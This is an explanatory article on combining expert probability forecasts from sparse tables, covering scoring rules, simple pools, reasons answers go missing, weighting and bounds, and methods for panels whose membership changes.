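# Pooling Expert Forecasts When Each Expert Answers Only a Few Questions

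## The problem of a mostly empty forecast table

Forecast pooling combines several people's forecasts of the same event into one. Histories of the subject usually begin with the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 studied a game of guessing the weight of an ox. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) recounts that the mean of 800 guesses came within a pound of the true weight, 1,198 pounds. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) describe the methods that followed, starting with weighted averages of experts' probabilities in the early 1960s, then weights chosen to make the combined forecast vary as little as possible, and then methods that score each expert against known answers. They found no settled theory of how to combine opinions, and they list missing predictions among the field's major challenges.

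Galton's crowd answered one question, but a panel of specialists often has dozens or hundreds to answer. Their forecasts can be recorded in a forecast table, with one row per expert and one column per question. Each cell holds the expert's probability for that question, or is empty if the expert didn't answer. A table is sparse when most of its cells are empty. To pool the forecasts is to combine those in the table, despite the gaps, into one probability per question. The combined forecast is also called a pool.

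*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for combining forecasts typically assume a fixed group of forecasters whose answers are all on record. Real panels seldom have both a fixed membership and a complete set of answers.

### How empty real tables are

One of the largest collections of such forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the university-based team that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) analyses forecasts from 2,365 of its members on 166 questions, such as whether Japan's Nikkei share index would close at or above 9,500 on a given day. The median expert answered 36 questions, and a quarter answered 14 or fewer, though at least one answered them all.

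Limiting the table to the most active forecasters still leaves much of it empty. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) included only the hundred most active forecasters from the project's second year. In the table of their latest forecasts made 30 to 60 days before each question was due to close, about 42% of the cells were empty. For forecasts made 90 to 120 days ahead, the figure was 51%.

Cells stay empty for three main reasons. The first is that sometimes the organiser assigned each person only a few questions. In *ForecastBench*, a test that compares language models with human forecasters, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave each of 500 members of the public 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Each person's other 180 cells are empty because they never saw those questions.

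In the study behind *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), by contrast, participants could answer as many or as few of the open questions as they liked. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones, so these choices carry information about the people who make them.

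The third reason is that people join and leave. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists about growth, inflation and unemployment every quarter since 1968. *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters* (Bürgi, 2023) counts almost 450 contributors over 210 quarters, with an average of 19 contributions each. Even within 2020, contributors missed about a quarter of the rounds. Johnson and colleagues describe the same pattern in the European Central Bank's survey, which has drawn more than 130 forecasters since it began, more than half of whom do not take part regularly.

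The following table puts four of these panels side by side. The shares of empty cells follow from the other columns.

| Panel | Source | People | Questions | Mean answered per person | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2013 | Satopää and colleagues | 2,365 | 166 | 55 | 67% |
| Free-choice online study | *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* | 2,240 | 375 | at most 44 | at least 88% |
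| ForecastBench public survey | Karger and colleagues | 500 | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| US Survey of Professional Forecasters, 1968–2021 | Bürgi | almost 450 | 210 quarterly rounds | 19 | about 91% |

The second row gives only bounds because its 98,258 forecasts include people's updates to their own earlier answers. The last row counts each quarterly round as one column of the forecast table. The economists in that row forecast quantities rather than the probability of an event.

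Some forecast tables are full. In one of the 14 datasets that Wang and colleagues used, 20 people answered all 90 questions, which they had received as a single batch. Giving out all the questions at once is feasible for a short test but much harder for a tournament that adds questions over many months. Researchers can also make a table fuller by discarding rows. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed Good Judgment Project data from only the 241 of 1,593 participants who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. They acknowledged the drawback that frequent forecasters "undoubtedly differ" from infrequent ones.

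### Two tasks, one table

A forecast table can have many answers per question but few per expert. In the data of Satopää and colleagues, the least popular question drew 212 experts and the average one drew 784, so every question had plenty of opinions to pool into a probability. But half of the experts gave 36 answers or fewer, which left little evidence for judging how good each of them was.

It helps to separate estimating the probability of each event, which means working down a column of the table, from estimating how good each expert is, which means working along a row. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, treat the second task as a field of its own, guided by the question "Who is good at prediction?", and observe that research on the wisdom of crowds had largely taken individual skill as given. The tasks are related, since a pool may give better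 experts more weight. But a method can do well at one and badly at the other, and the reasons for failing at each are different.

In smaller panels, each expert may answer few questions and each question may get few forecasts. Karger and colleagues also recruited 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and again assigned each of them 20 random questions, with the option of answering more. Questions received eight forecasts on average, and some received only three. With only three forecasts, the pooled forecast depends heavily on who happened to answer.

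### Scoring a forecast

Both tasks need a measure of accuracy. For events that either happen or do not, the usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Some authors, including Wang and colleagues and Atanasov and Himmelstein, double the score, so that it runs from 0 to 2 and the baseline becomes 0.5. Readers therefore need to check which scale each paper uses before comparing scores.

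Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, an expert gets her lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting what she believes. If she believes that an event has a 0.7 chance and reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she reports 0.9 and to 0.30 if she reports 1. If the score used the gap without squaring it, reporting 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 1 would give 0.30, so she would do better by pretending to be certain.

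A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier, writing in the weather forecasting literature in 1950, with the first attempt to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The incentive to be honest applies only to forecasters who are trying to get the best expected score. The Good Judgment Project published leaderboards of its top 20 forecasters, and *Partial Information Framework* warns that competing for rank may undo this incentive, because a forecaster who wants to finish first has reason to gamble.

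For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows where the honesty comes from. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero when p equals q. The forecaster cannot change the first term. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, states as a formal proposition that q(1 − q) is the lowest expected score anyone can reach. This minimum is 0.25 for an event with a true probability of 0.5, and 0.09 for one with a true probability of 0.1. Two forecasters who both knew the true probabilities could therefore get different average scores if they answered different questions.

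The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a strictly proper rule. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event fails to happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score, from 2.3 to 4.6. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Any claim that one expert beats another is therefore a claim about their scores under a particular rule.

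### Three basic pools

The simplest pool is the mean, which is the sum of the forecasts in a column divided by the number of experts who answered. McAndrew and colleagues found it called "equal-weighting", "unweighted" and "50-50 weighting" in the literature. The median is the middle forecast when the column is sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even. Moving an outlying forecast further out does not change it. Karger and colleagues used the median to represent each of their human groups.

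The third pool uses the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. For n experts, the method multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the experts' log odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p), and converting back gives the same probability.

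Log odds have no upper or lower limit, and they stretch the ends of the probability scale. In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.99 has 4.6. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore slightly larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, so the odds-based pool gives more influence to confident forecasts.

If two experts forecast 0.6 and 0.9, the mean and median are both 0.75. The odds-based pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, which is √(1.5 × 9), or about 3.67. That corresponds to a probability of 3.67/4.67, or about 0.79. The odds-based pool has a better Brier score than the mean if the event happens (0.046 against 0.063) and a worse one if it doesn't (0.618 against 0.563). With a third forecast of 0.65, all three pools differ. The median is 0.65, the mean is 0.72 and the odds-based pool is 0.75.

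When forecasts are pooled by multiplying their odds, a single forecast of 0 makes the product zero, whatever the other experts think. *Partial Information Framework* avoided this by replacing forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, but these replacement values still have a great deal of influence. For example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.001 have a mean of about 0.30 and an odds-based pool of about 0.04.

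The odds-based pool is also open to an objection in principle, because it can return probabilities that do not add up when the questions in a table are logically linked. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, of which exactly one must happen, and three experts, who each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each event one third, for a total of 100%. The odds-based pool gives each event 32.5%, which leaves about 2.5% of the probability unassigned.

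In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used a model of how experts arrive at probabilities to derive a pool with one adjustable parameter. Pools of this kind average the log odds and multiply the result by a constant; a constant of 1 gives the geometric mean of odds. Wang and colleagues compared such a pool, with a constant of 2, to the plain mean and two more elaborate methods on their 14 datasets. Each method did well on some datasets, but none did so consistently. The sensible default is probably to compute more than one pool and look closely wherever they disagree.

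### Ana, Ben and Cleo

A small invented table shows the difficulty. Questions 1 and 2 are about AI capability events, both of which happen. Questions 3 and 4 are about labour market events, neither of which happens. Ana works in machine learning and answers only questions 1 and 2. Ben is a labour economist and answers only questions 3 and 4. Cleo is a generalist and answers all four.

| | Question 1 (AI) | Question 2 (AI) | Question 3 (labour) | Question 4 (labour) | Mean Brier score |
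|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | – | 0.125 |
| Ben | – | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.156 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

Only four of the twelve cells are empty, so this table is much fuller than those of the real panels. It is easy to pool because each column has two forecasts. The means are 0.5, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.075, and the odds-based pools are similar, at 0.5, 0.60, 0.14 and 0.07. Over the four questions, the means have an average Brier score of 0.110 and the odds-based pools 0.108. Both are better than Cleo's 0.156, a fair comparison because she answered the same four questions.

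The same arithmetic gives each expert's own scores. Ana's two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.125. Ben's are 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.025. Cleo's are 0.36, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0025, with a mean of 0.156. All three means are better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would earn. Ben has the best mean by a wide margin, and Cleo, the only one who answered every question, has the worst.

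But Waghmare and Ziegel compare two forecasters by averaging their scores over the same cases, and Ana and Ben have no cases in common. Merkle and colleagues liken this to judging two weather forecasters when one has predicted rain in Seattle and the other rain in Phoenix. Ben may be the best of the three, or he may have had easier questions.

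## Why answers are missing and when that biases the pool

Ana and Ben each answered only the questions in their own field, and their reasons for skipping the others matter both for scoring them and for pooling their forecasts. If Ben avoided the AI questions because he found them harder, his score of 0.025 makes him look better than he is. And if economists who doubt that an AI milestone will arrive tend to skip the question about it, the mean forecast for that question will be too high, even if every forecast is honest.

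Statisticians distinguish three cases of missing answers, based on what affects the chance that an expert answers. Answers are missing completely at random if that chance is unrelated to who the expert is or what she would have said. Karger and colleagues created such gaps by randomly choosing 20 questions for each person.

Answers are missing at random if the chance that an answer is missing depends only on things the organiser has on record. For example, machine learning researchers might answer an AI question more often than economists, while within each profession optimists and doubters are equally likely to answer. The name is misleading because these gaps follow a pattern, but the organiser can correct for that pattern using the experts' recorded professions.

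Answers are missing not at random if, after accounting for all the recorded data, the chance that an answer is missing still depends on the forecast the expert would have given or on unrecorded skill. For example, an economist who thinks a milestone is unlikely might not answer because her colleagues would disagree.

Let x be the recorded facts about an expert and y the forecast she would give. If answers are missing completely at random, the chance that she answers is constant. If they are missing at random, it depends only on x. If they are missing not at random, it also depends on y, or on skill that x doesn't capture.

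### Lotteries and free choice

When a lottery decides who answers, the forecasts in a column are a random sample of those the whole panel would have given. Their mean may be off by luck, especially with only three forecasts, but it is as likely to be too high as too low, and the error shrinks as more people answer. This holds only if people answer all the questions they draw and no others. The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' study could also answer questions of their own choosing, and the lottery does not prevent bias from those extra answers.

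The organiser's choice of questions can also distort forecasters' scores. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI models on events in simulated worlds, gives a toy model in which the organiser selects questions by the probability that people are trying to forecast. Suppose that events have an average probability of 0.1 and that the questions contain no clue about which events are likelier, so the best forecast is 0.1 every time. The organiser then picks questions whose true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected Brier score of a forecaster who always answers 0.1 exceeds the unavoidable minimum by 1/12 + (0.1 − 0.5)², or about 0.24. Someone who always answers 0.5 exceeds it by only 1/12, or about 0.08. Selecting on facts that the forecaster can see, such as the time until the question resolves, does not have this effect.

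Missing answers are harder to deal with when experts choose which questions to answer. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) write in *An IRT forecasting model* that one can "safely assume" that forecasters choose strategically, favouring topics they know and events that look easy, and that this usually makes them seem more expert than they are. The Good Judgment Project asked participants to minimise their average Brier score over the questions they chose. Even a perfect forecaster expects a worse score on an even bet than on a lopsided one, so a participant could improve her average just by avoiding even bets, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this.

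### A pool that is 15 points too high

Suppose that 100 experts could answer a question. Half of them would say 80% and half would say 20%, so the mean of the full panel is 50%. The experts in the high group answer with probability 0.6 and those in the low group with probability 0.2. On average the organiser receives 30 forecasts of 80% and 10 of 20%, and their mean is

(30 × 80% + 10 × 20%) / 40 = 65%

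A bigger panel would not help. With 10,000 experts and the same response rates, the mean would still be about 65%, and the organiser would have more confidence in it. The median is even less accurate, at 80%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mean by weighting each answer by one divided by the probability of receiving it. Each forecast of 80% counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67 experts, and each forecast of 20% counts as 1/0.2, or 5 experts. The 30 high answers then count as 50 experts, as do the 10 low answers, which brings the mean back to 50%.

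The correction makes the result noisier, because a few people carry a lot of weight. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 40 weighted answers here are about as precise as 30 equally weighted ones. The correction also fails completely if some group never answers, because that group has no answers to weight up.

The organiser needs to know the response probabilities, and how to find them depends on why the answers are missing. If the high group were all machine learning researchers and the low group all economists, the organiser could see from the records that 30 of the 50 researchers and 10 of the 50 economists had replied. The answers would then be missing at random, and the organiser could calculate the weights from these counts. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses the same idea to check how much its designers' selection of questions matters. It weights each question by essentially the number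 of candidates in its group divided by the number chosen.

If no recorded information distinguishes the two groups, the organiser sees 40 forecasts and cannot work out the weights. The same forecasts could have come from a panel in which 75 experts would say 80%, 25 would say 20%, and each expert answers with probability 0.4. The right answer for that panel is 65%, but no statistical test on the forecasts alone can distinguish the two panels.

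### Bounds when the response rates are unknown

Without the response probabilities, the organiser can still work out how wrong the mean might be. If all 60 silent experts would have said 0%, the mean of the full panel is 0.4 × 65% = 26%. If they would all have said 100%, it is 26% + 60% = 86%. In general, if a share r of the panel answers and their mean is m, the full mean lies between

r × m and r × m + (1 − r)

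The width of this range equals the share of experts who did not answer. In the free-choice online study described earlier, at least 88% of the cells were empty, so the ranges would be at least 88 percentage points wide on average. If more than half of the panel did not answer, the missing answers could put the median anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Assumptions narrow the range, and it's better to state them openly. If the organiser assumes that the missing forecasts would all have been between 20% and 80%, the range shrinks to between 38% and 74%. Another approach is to ask how much response rates would have to differ to change the conclusion. If the high group were twice as likely to answer as the low group, the corrected mean would be 56%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 50%. Someone who only needs to know whether the panel's mean is above 40% could then accept that it is,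 unless there is reason to suspect a ratio worse than three to one.

### Gaps in surveys of economists

Missing answers have misled researchers studying surveys of professional forecasters. Studies had often found that individual economists in these surveys were biased, and researchers debated whether the economists were irrational or had more to lose from errors in one direction. Bürgi (2017), in *Bias, rationality and asymmetric loss functions*, showed that the pattern of missing observations explains much of the apparent bias.

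Suppose that every forecaster overestimates growth by 2 points in a recession quarter and underestimates it by half a point in each of four normal quarters. Each forecaster's errors average zero over the five quarters. An economist who made the same forecasts as everyone else but missed the recession survey has an average error of minus half a point, so she looks like a habitual pessimist.

Bürgi (2023) notes that removing the gaps by keeping only the economists who answered every round can bias the sample, because the gaps are not necessarily random. Some methods of comparing forecasters leave the gaps blank instead, which implicitly assumes that the economists would have performed about as well in the rounds they missed as in the rounds they answered.

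Bürgi also used two simulations to compare several ways of filling in missing forecasts (described in the next section). The first deleted a tenth of the survey entries at random. The second kept the survey's real pattern of gaps, including the long absences, and filled the rest of the table with randomly drawn forecasts. When the methods were ranked by closeness to the deleted values, copying the most similar forecaster averaged 4.3 out of seven in the first simulation and a worse 6.4 in the second. Some of that drop may come from the second simulation having roughly six times as many gaps. Because its forecasts were drawn at random, absence was unrelated to the economists' views. A method that handles these clustered gaps well could therefore still fail when experts' silence depends on their opinions.

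### Do good forecasters choose different questions?

In a 2017 study, Merkle and colleagues examined question choice using data from the Good Judgment Project, where participants picked their own questions. They extended an item response model, a type of statistical model explained in a later section, to estimate forecasting ability from both people's forecasts and the questions they chose. The extended model could make use of good forecasters' tendency to choose more questions. After comparing it with a simpler model, the researchers concluded that data on these choices can improve estimates of ability beyond what the forecasts provide. They add that scoring people this way could give them a reason to take part more often.

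This finding is a reason for caution about analysing only the busiest participants. Bo and colleagues started with the 241 frequent forecasters mentioned earlier, whose table was missing only 8% of its entries, and treated those gaps as missing at random. With so few gaps, that assumption can cause little bias within the group. But the thousands of forecasters left out were probably less able on average, so the results may not apply to them.

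Tournament data can't show how the same people would have done if they couldn't choose their questions. Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, tested the effect of choice in an experiment using trivia questions with two possible answers. In the version with easier questions, 83 online participants saw 100 questions in blocks of 20. From each block, 39 randomly assigned participants chose five questions to answer, while the other 44 had to answer five picked at random. The choosers got 86% right and the others 67%. Because the groups were assigned at random, the gap came from the freedom to choose and had little to do with who knew more trivia.

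Choosers gravitated to easy questions and between them left seven of the 100 unanswered. But they also did better when Bennett compared the groups question by question, with 79% of their answers correct on the average question, against 67% in the other group. They must therefore have had some sense of what they personally knew. This also helped the pool. Even when Bennett counted the seven unanswered questions as wrong, the choosers' majority vote was right on 79% of questions and the other group's on 73%. With a harder set of questions, the difference in individual accuracy was too small to be conclusive (54% against 49%), though the crowd still seemed to benefit.

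So free choice made individuals look more knowledgeable than they were, but it also improved the pool. This shows a limit of inverse-probability weighting, which estimates what the whole panel would have said. If the members who didn't answer would only have guessed, that estimate is a worse forecast than the biased pool. It's not clear how far the result extends from trivia to forecasting, where people are less able to tell whether they know the answer. Bennett expects the benefit to shrink where people judge their own knowledge badly, and to reverse where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

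### Modelling the propensity to respond

If willingness to answer is related to ability, a model can estimate the two together. A response-propensity model gives each expert a second trait, the propensity to respond, alongside ability. In a simple version, the probability that expert i answers question j is

1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ + cⱼ))

where wᵢ is the expert's propensity and cⱼ is the popularity of the question. An expert with w = 0 answers a question with c = 0 half the time, and an expert with w = 1 answers it 73% of the time.

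The model also estimates the correlation between propensity and ability across the panel. Suppose both traits follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.4. An expert whose propensity is one standard deviation above average then has an expected ability 0.4 standard deviations above average, before anyone scores her forecasts. Her scores then raise or lower this estimate. Using the correlation helps most with experts who have few scores. If the correlation is zero, the pattern of answers adds no information about ability.

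The model's weak point is its assumption that an expert's silence on a particular question is unrelated to what she would have said, given her two traits and the question's popularity. If she answered every question except the one on which she disagrees with her colleagues, the model would not account for her disagreement.

Bennett built a more detailed model for the trivia experiment. It estimates whether each person believes she knows the answer to each question, which depends on her general skill and on how familiar the question is. That belief affects both whether she chooses the question and how likely she is to get it right. The model estimated average skill at 0.00 for the choosers and −0.09 for the other group. Such a negligible difference is the right result for randomly assigned groups, whereas raw accuracy would have suggested a wide gap. This was a fairly easy test, since the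 model started from the assumption that both groups were equally skilled. The model also predicted 79% accuracy for the choosers, who actually achieved 86%.

### What a specialist's silence means

Atanasov and Himmelstein list the questions that forecasters skip as a possible signal of skill. The evidence supports a link between skipping and skill, but its direction differs between studies. In the tournament data, people who answered more questions tended to be better forecasters. Bennett found something close to the opposite in another trivia experiment, which mixed 94 ordinary questions with six that had no correct answer, such as one about the symptoms of an invented disease. The 35 participants could skip any question. Those who skipped more of the impossible questions also skipped more of the ordinary ones, and they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 (and 0.58 in a repeat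 with 32 people). Skipped questions did not count against the accuracy that participants saw, so some of this may be the selection effect again. The results probably conflict because answering many questions in a tournament takes months of effort, whereas people skip questions in a half-hour quiz mainly because they don't know the answers.

If an expert skips a question because she doesn't know the answer, the pool is usually better without her guess, and giving extra weight to people like her would only add noise. Skipping it should lower the estimate of what she knows about that topic, but it is also a reason to trust the answers she does give. Lack of knowledge seems to have been the main reason people skipped questions in Bennett's quiz. Participants who reported their confidence on a question they had skipped averaged 56%, barely better than a coin toss, compared with 86% on the questions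 they answered.

An expert who ran out of time may know as much as anyone, so her missing answers don't count against her. The organiser can ignore the gap when pooling unless busy people hold different views. If they do, and the organiser has recorded something that tracks busyness, such as seniority, weighting can correct for the bias. For comparing experts' scores, *Improving the Computation of Brier Scores for Evaluating Expert-Elicited Judgements* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2021) recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the result. Its usual form assumes that answers are missing at random, which is reasonable for a busy expert but much less so for one who picks only the questions she feels comfortable with.

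Fear of being wrong is the most damaging reason for a missing answer, because the expert has a view and withholds it. If the fear is greater for unpopular views, the pool leans toward the popular one, as in the example where the mean came out at 65%. The organiser then has to weight the answers using an outside estimate of who stays silent, or else settle for bounds. Changing the rules may work better. Bennett describes an earlier experiment with 92 students in Israel, in which researchers presented the same kind of scoring as either gains or losses. Students answered fewer questions when it was presented as gains, whether or not the questions had a correct answer. The presentation didn't change what students knew, so ignorance alone can't explain why they skipped questions.

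Some scoring schemes treat all missing answers alike, whatever the reason for them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) multiplies each forecaster's normalised accuracy by the share of the season's questions she answered, so someone who answered 10 of 100 keeps a tenth of her score. This stops a lucky newcomer from topping the list, but it equally penalises an excellent specialist who answered only questions in her own field.

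It is often easier to ask people why they skipped a question than to model why they did. An organiser who doesn't know the reasons can also follow up a random sample of the experts who skipped it and press them for an answer. In the example with 100 experts, 20 of the 60 who didn't answer would say 80% and 40 would say 20%. A random 12 of them would include about 4 who would say 80% and 8 who would say 20%, with a mean of 40%. Weighting this mean and the 65% mean of the 40 who answered by the size of each group gives 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%, which is the full panel's mean.

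## Pooling a panel whose members keep changing

Following up with silent experts suits a one-time survey. But when a panel reports every month or quarter, different people answer each time, so the pooled forecast can change even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose five economists forecast next year's inflation at 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.1% and 4.5%, for a mean of 2.5%. The economist who forecast 4.5% then leaves the panel, and the other four repeat their forecasts. The mean drops to 2.0%. Someone who saw only the means could conclude that economists had become less worried about inflation.

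The pooled uncertainty changes even more. If each economist's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of the five curves has a standard deviation of 1.12 points and gives inflation a 17% chance of exceeding 4%. Without Eva's curve, the standard deviation drops to 0.51 points and the chance drops to almost zero. The median forecast barely moves, from 2.1% to 2.05%.

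Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented this problem in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They recommended following individual forecasters over time or, if an average is needed, taking it over a group with fixed membership. In the example, that group is the four who stayed, and their mean doesn't change.

They also proposed bounds for cases where some people answered in only one of two rounds (Clements, 2021, *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*). The bounds assume that these people's views changed by an amount within the range seen among those who answered both times. If the four stayers had revised their forecasts by between −0.2 and +0.1 points, Eva's unseen revision would lie in the same range. The possible values for the change in the five-person mean would then span only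 0.06 points.

How much turnover matters depends on how many people come and go and whether they differ from the regulars. Clements counted about 39 respondents a quarter in the US survey between 1991 and 2014, with an average of 1.4 joining and 1.4 leaving. Both joiners and leavers gave less accurate probability distributions for inflation than the others. He found no such difference for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), although leavers' single-number forecasts were worse. The evidence that leavers were worse at forecasting inflation weakened once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Permanent departures are therefore a modest problem in that survey, but regulars who skip a round add to it. Clements cites research suggesting that fewer people answer the European Central Bank's survey when uncertainty is high, which is when its users most need it.

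### The usual fixes

A fixed group shows whether opinion has moved, but the organiser still has to publish a forecast for the latest quarter, which requires an assumption about Eva. The table shows the results of four common rules for handling her absence, assuming her forecasts over the years have averaged 3.0%.

| Rule | Assumption about Eva | Her filled-in forecast | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whoever is present | She would have matched the others' mean | 2.0% | 2.0% |
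| Carry her last answer forward | Her view has not changed | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Fill in her own average | She would have said what she usually says | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Bürgi's signal extraction | She would have kept most of her distance from the mean | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Averaging only the forecasters who answered also involves a guess, because it gives the same pool as filling every gap with the mean of the answers received. Carrying the last answer forward removes the jump in this example but works badly when there is news. If the other four had all cut their forecasts by a point, Eva would probably have cut hers too, yet she would still count as 4.5%. Filling in her own average has a similar weakness, since it can add a forecast typical of calm years during a crisis.

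Researchers often begin by dropping the least regular members, which leaves fewer gaps to fill. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) started with 103 people who had contributed to the European Central Bank's survey between 1999 and 2019, all of whom had missed at least one survey. Excluding everyone who had missed more than four surveys in a row left 18. The researchers then sorted these 18 into five groups by past accuracy and filled each remaining gap with the average forecast of the missing person's group. This assumes that equally accurate forecasters make similar forecasts, which is doubtful because one may habitually forecast too high and another too low.

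### Bürgi's signal-extraction rule

The last rule in the table comes from a simple account of how people update. Bürgi assumes that a forecaster mixes her previous forecast of an event with a new signal about it, such as a data release:

new forecast = α × previous forecast + (1 − α) × signal

The best value of α is the signal's error variance divided by the sum of the error variances of the signal and the previous forecast. If the signal's error variance is four times that of the previous forecast, α is 0.8.

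Nobody can observe an absent forecaster's signal. But if forecasters mostly follow the same news, the panel's mean obeys the same equation with roughly the same signal, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

new forecast − new mean = α × (previous forecast − previous mean)

Eva's forecast was 2.0 points above the old mean. With an α of 0.8, it should now be 1.6 points above the new mean, at 3.6%. If the others had cut their forecasts by a point, her filled-in forecast would also have fallen by a point. Economists had used this rule since 2013, estimating α from each forecaster's past gaps from the mean, but it had no theoretical justification until Bürgi supplied one.

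The pool in the example still falls from 2.5% to 2.3%, partly because the rule shrinks Eva's gap. The rest of the fall is a composition effect that remains because her own forecast had raised the old mean from which the rule measures that gap. Even without shrinking (an α of 1), the pool would fall to 2.4%. In a panel of 40 people, this remaining effect would almost vanish.

In Bürgi's simulation with randomly deleted entries, the rule recovered forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth with a typical error of 0.16 points, compared with 0.22 for filling in the panel's mean and 0.34 for carrying the last answer forward. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the rule was again the most accurate, at 0.14, but carrying forward beat the mean (0.19 against 0.23), presumably because less news arrives about distant quarters.

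But the rule needs a forecast from the previous round, which was missing in about a quarter of cases. When Bürgi filled those remaining gaps with the panel's mean, most of the advantage disappeared. The error for the current quarter rose to 0.20, compared with 0.22 when the mean was used throughout.

Better guesses at the missing entries also did little to improve the pooled forecast. Bürgi handled the gaps in nine ways and combined the resulting forecasts in five, using the first 40 quarters for training and the last ten for testing. He compared the other treatments with filling the gaps with the panel's mean, and found only one difference that was significant even at the 10% level. Ten quarters are too few to detect anything but a large effect, but the result makes sense for a simple average, because errors in the filled-in forecasts partly cancel out.

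### Inferring an absent forecaster's view

Johnson and colleagues assume that a forecaster who doesn't report still has an opinion, and that other forecasters' reports are evidence about it. Their model gives every forecaster a hidden state, which represents the forecast she would make. Her own forecast informs this state directly when she reports, and the model estimates it from the other forecasters' states when she doesn't.

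The method extends Bayesian predictive synthesis, a framework that treats experts' forecasts as data and learns from outcomes how to combine them. The combined forecast comes from the equation

y = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + error

Here y is the outcome, x₁ is the first forecaster's hidden state and θ₁ is her weight. The intercept θ₀ can correct for errors that the whole panel shares. The weights need not add up to 1, and they change gradually as outcomes arrive.

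Suppose forecaster L leaves and only one colleague, C, remains. The model's estimate of L's state is

x_L = m_L + B(x_C − m_C)

where m_L and m_C are the forecasts that the model expected from each of them, and B is the number of points by which L's forecast tends to move when C's moves by one. Substituting this estimate into the first equation gives the rule for passing on L's weight:

new weight on C = θ_C + Bθ_L

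new intercept = θ₀ + θ_L(m_L − Bm_C)

With several colleagues, B becomes a set of regression coefficients, one per colleague, calculated from the covariances between the forecasters' states. The paper's formula for the intercept uses C's actual forecast instead of the expected one, m_C. This looks like a mistake, because the weight passed to C would then cancel out, and the paper's corresponding rule for newcomers uses the expected values.

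Suppose L has a weight of 0.4 and an expected forecast of 3%, C has a weight of 0.6 and an expected forecast of 2%, and the intercept is zero. If both forecast as expected, the pool is 2.4%. If L then leaves and B is 0.9, C's weight rises to 0.96 and the intercept to 0.48, so the pool is still 2.4% when C forecasts 2%. Dropping L and giving C all the weight would have lowered the pool to 2%.

If C instead says 2.5%, the model's estimate of L's missing forecast is 3.45%, and the pool rises to 2.88%. If the two forecasters' views were unrelated, B would be zero, C's weight would stay at 0.6, and L's expected contribution of 1.2 points would become part of the intercept, which doesn't depend on C's forecast.

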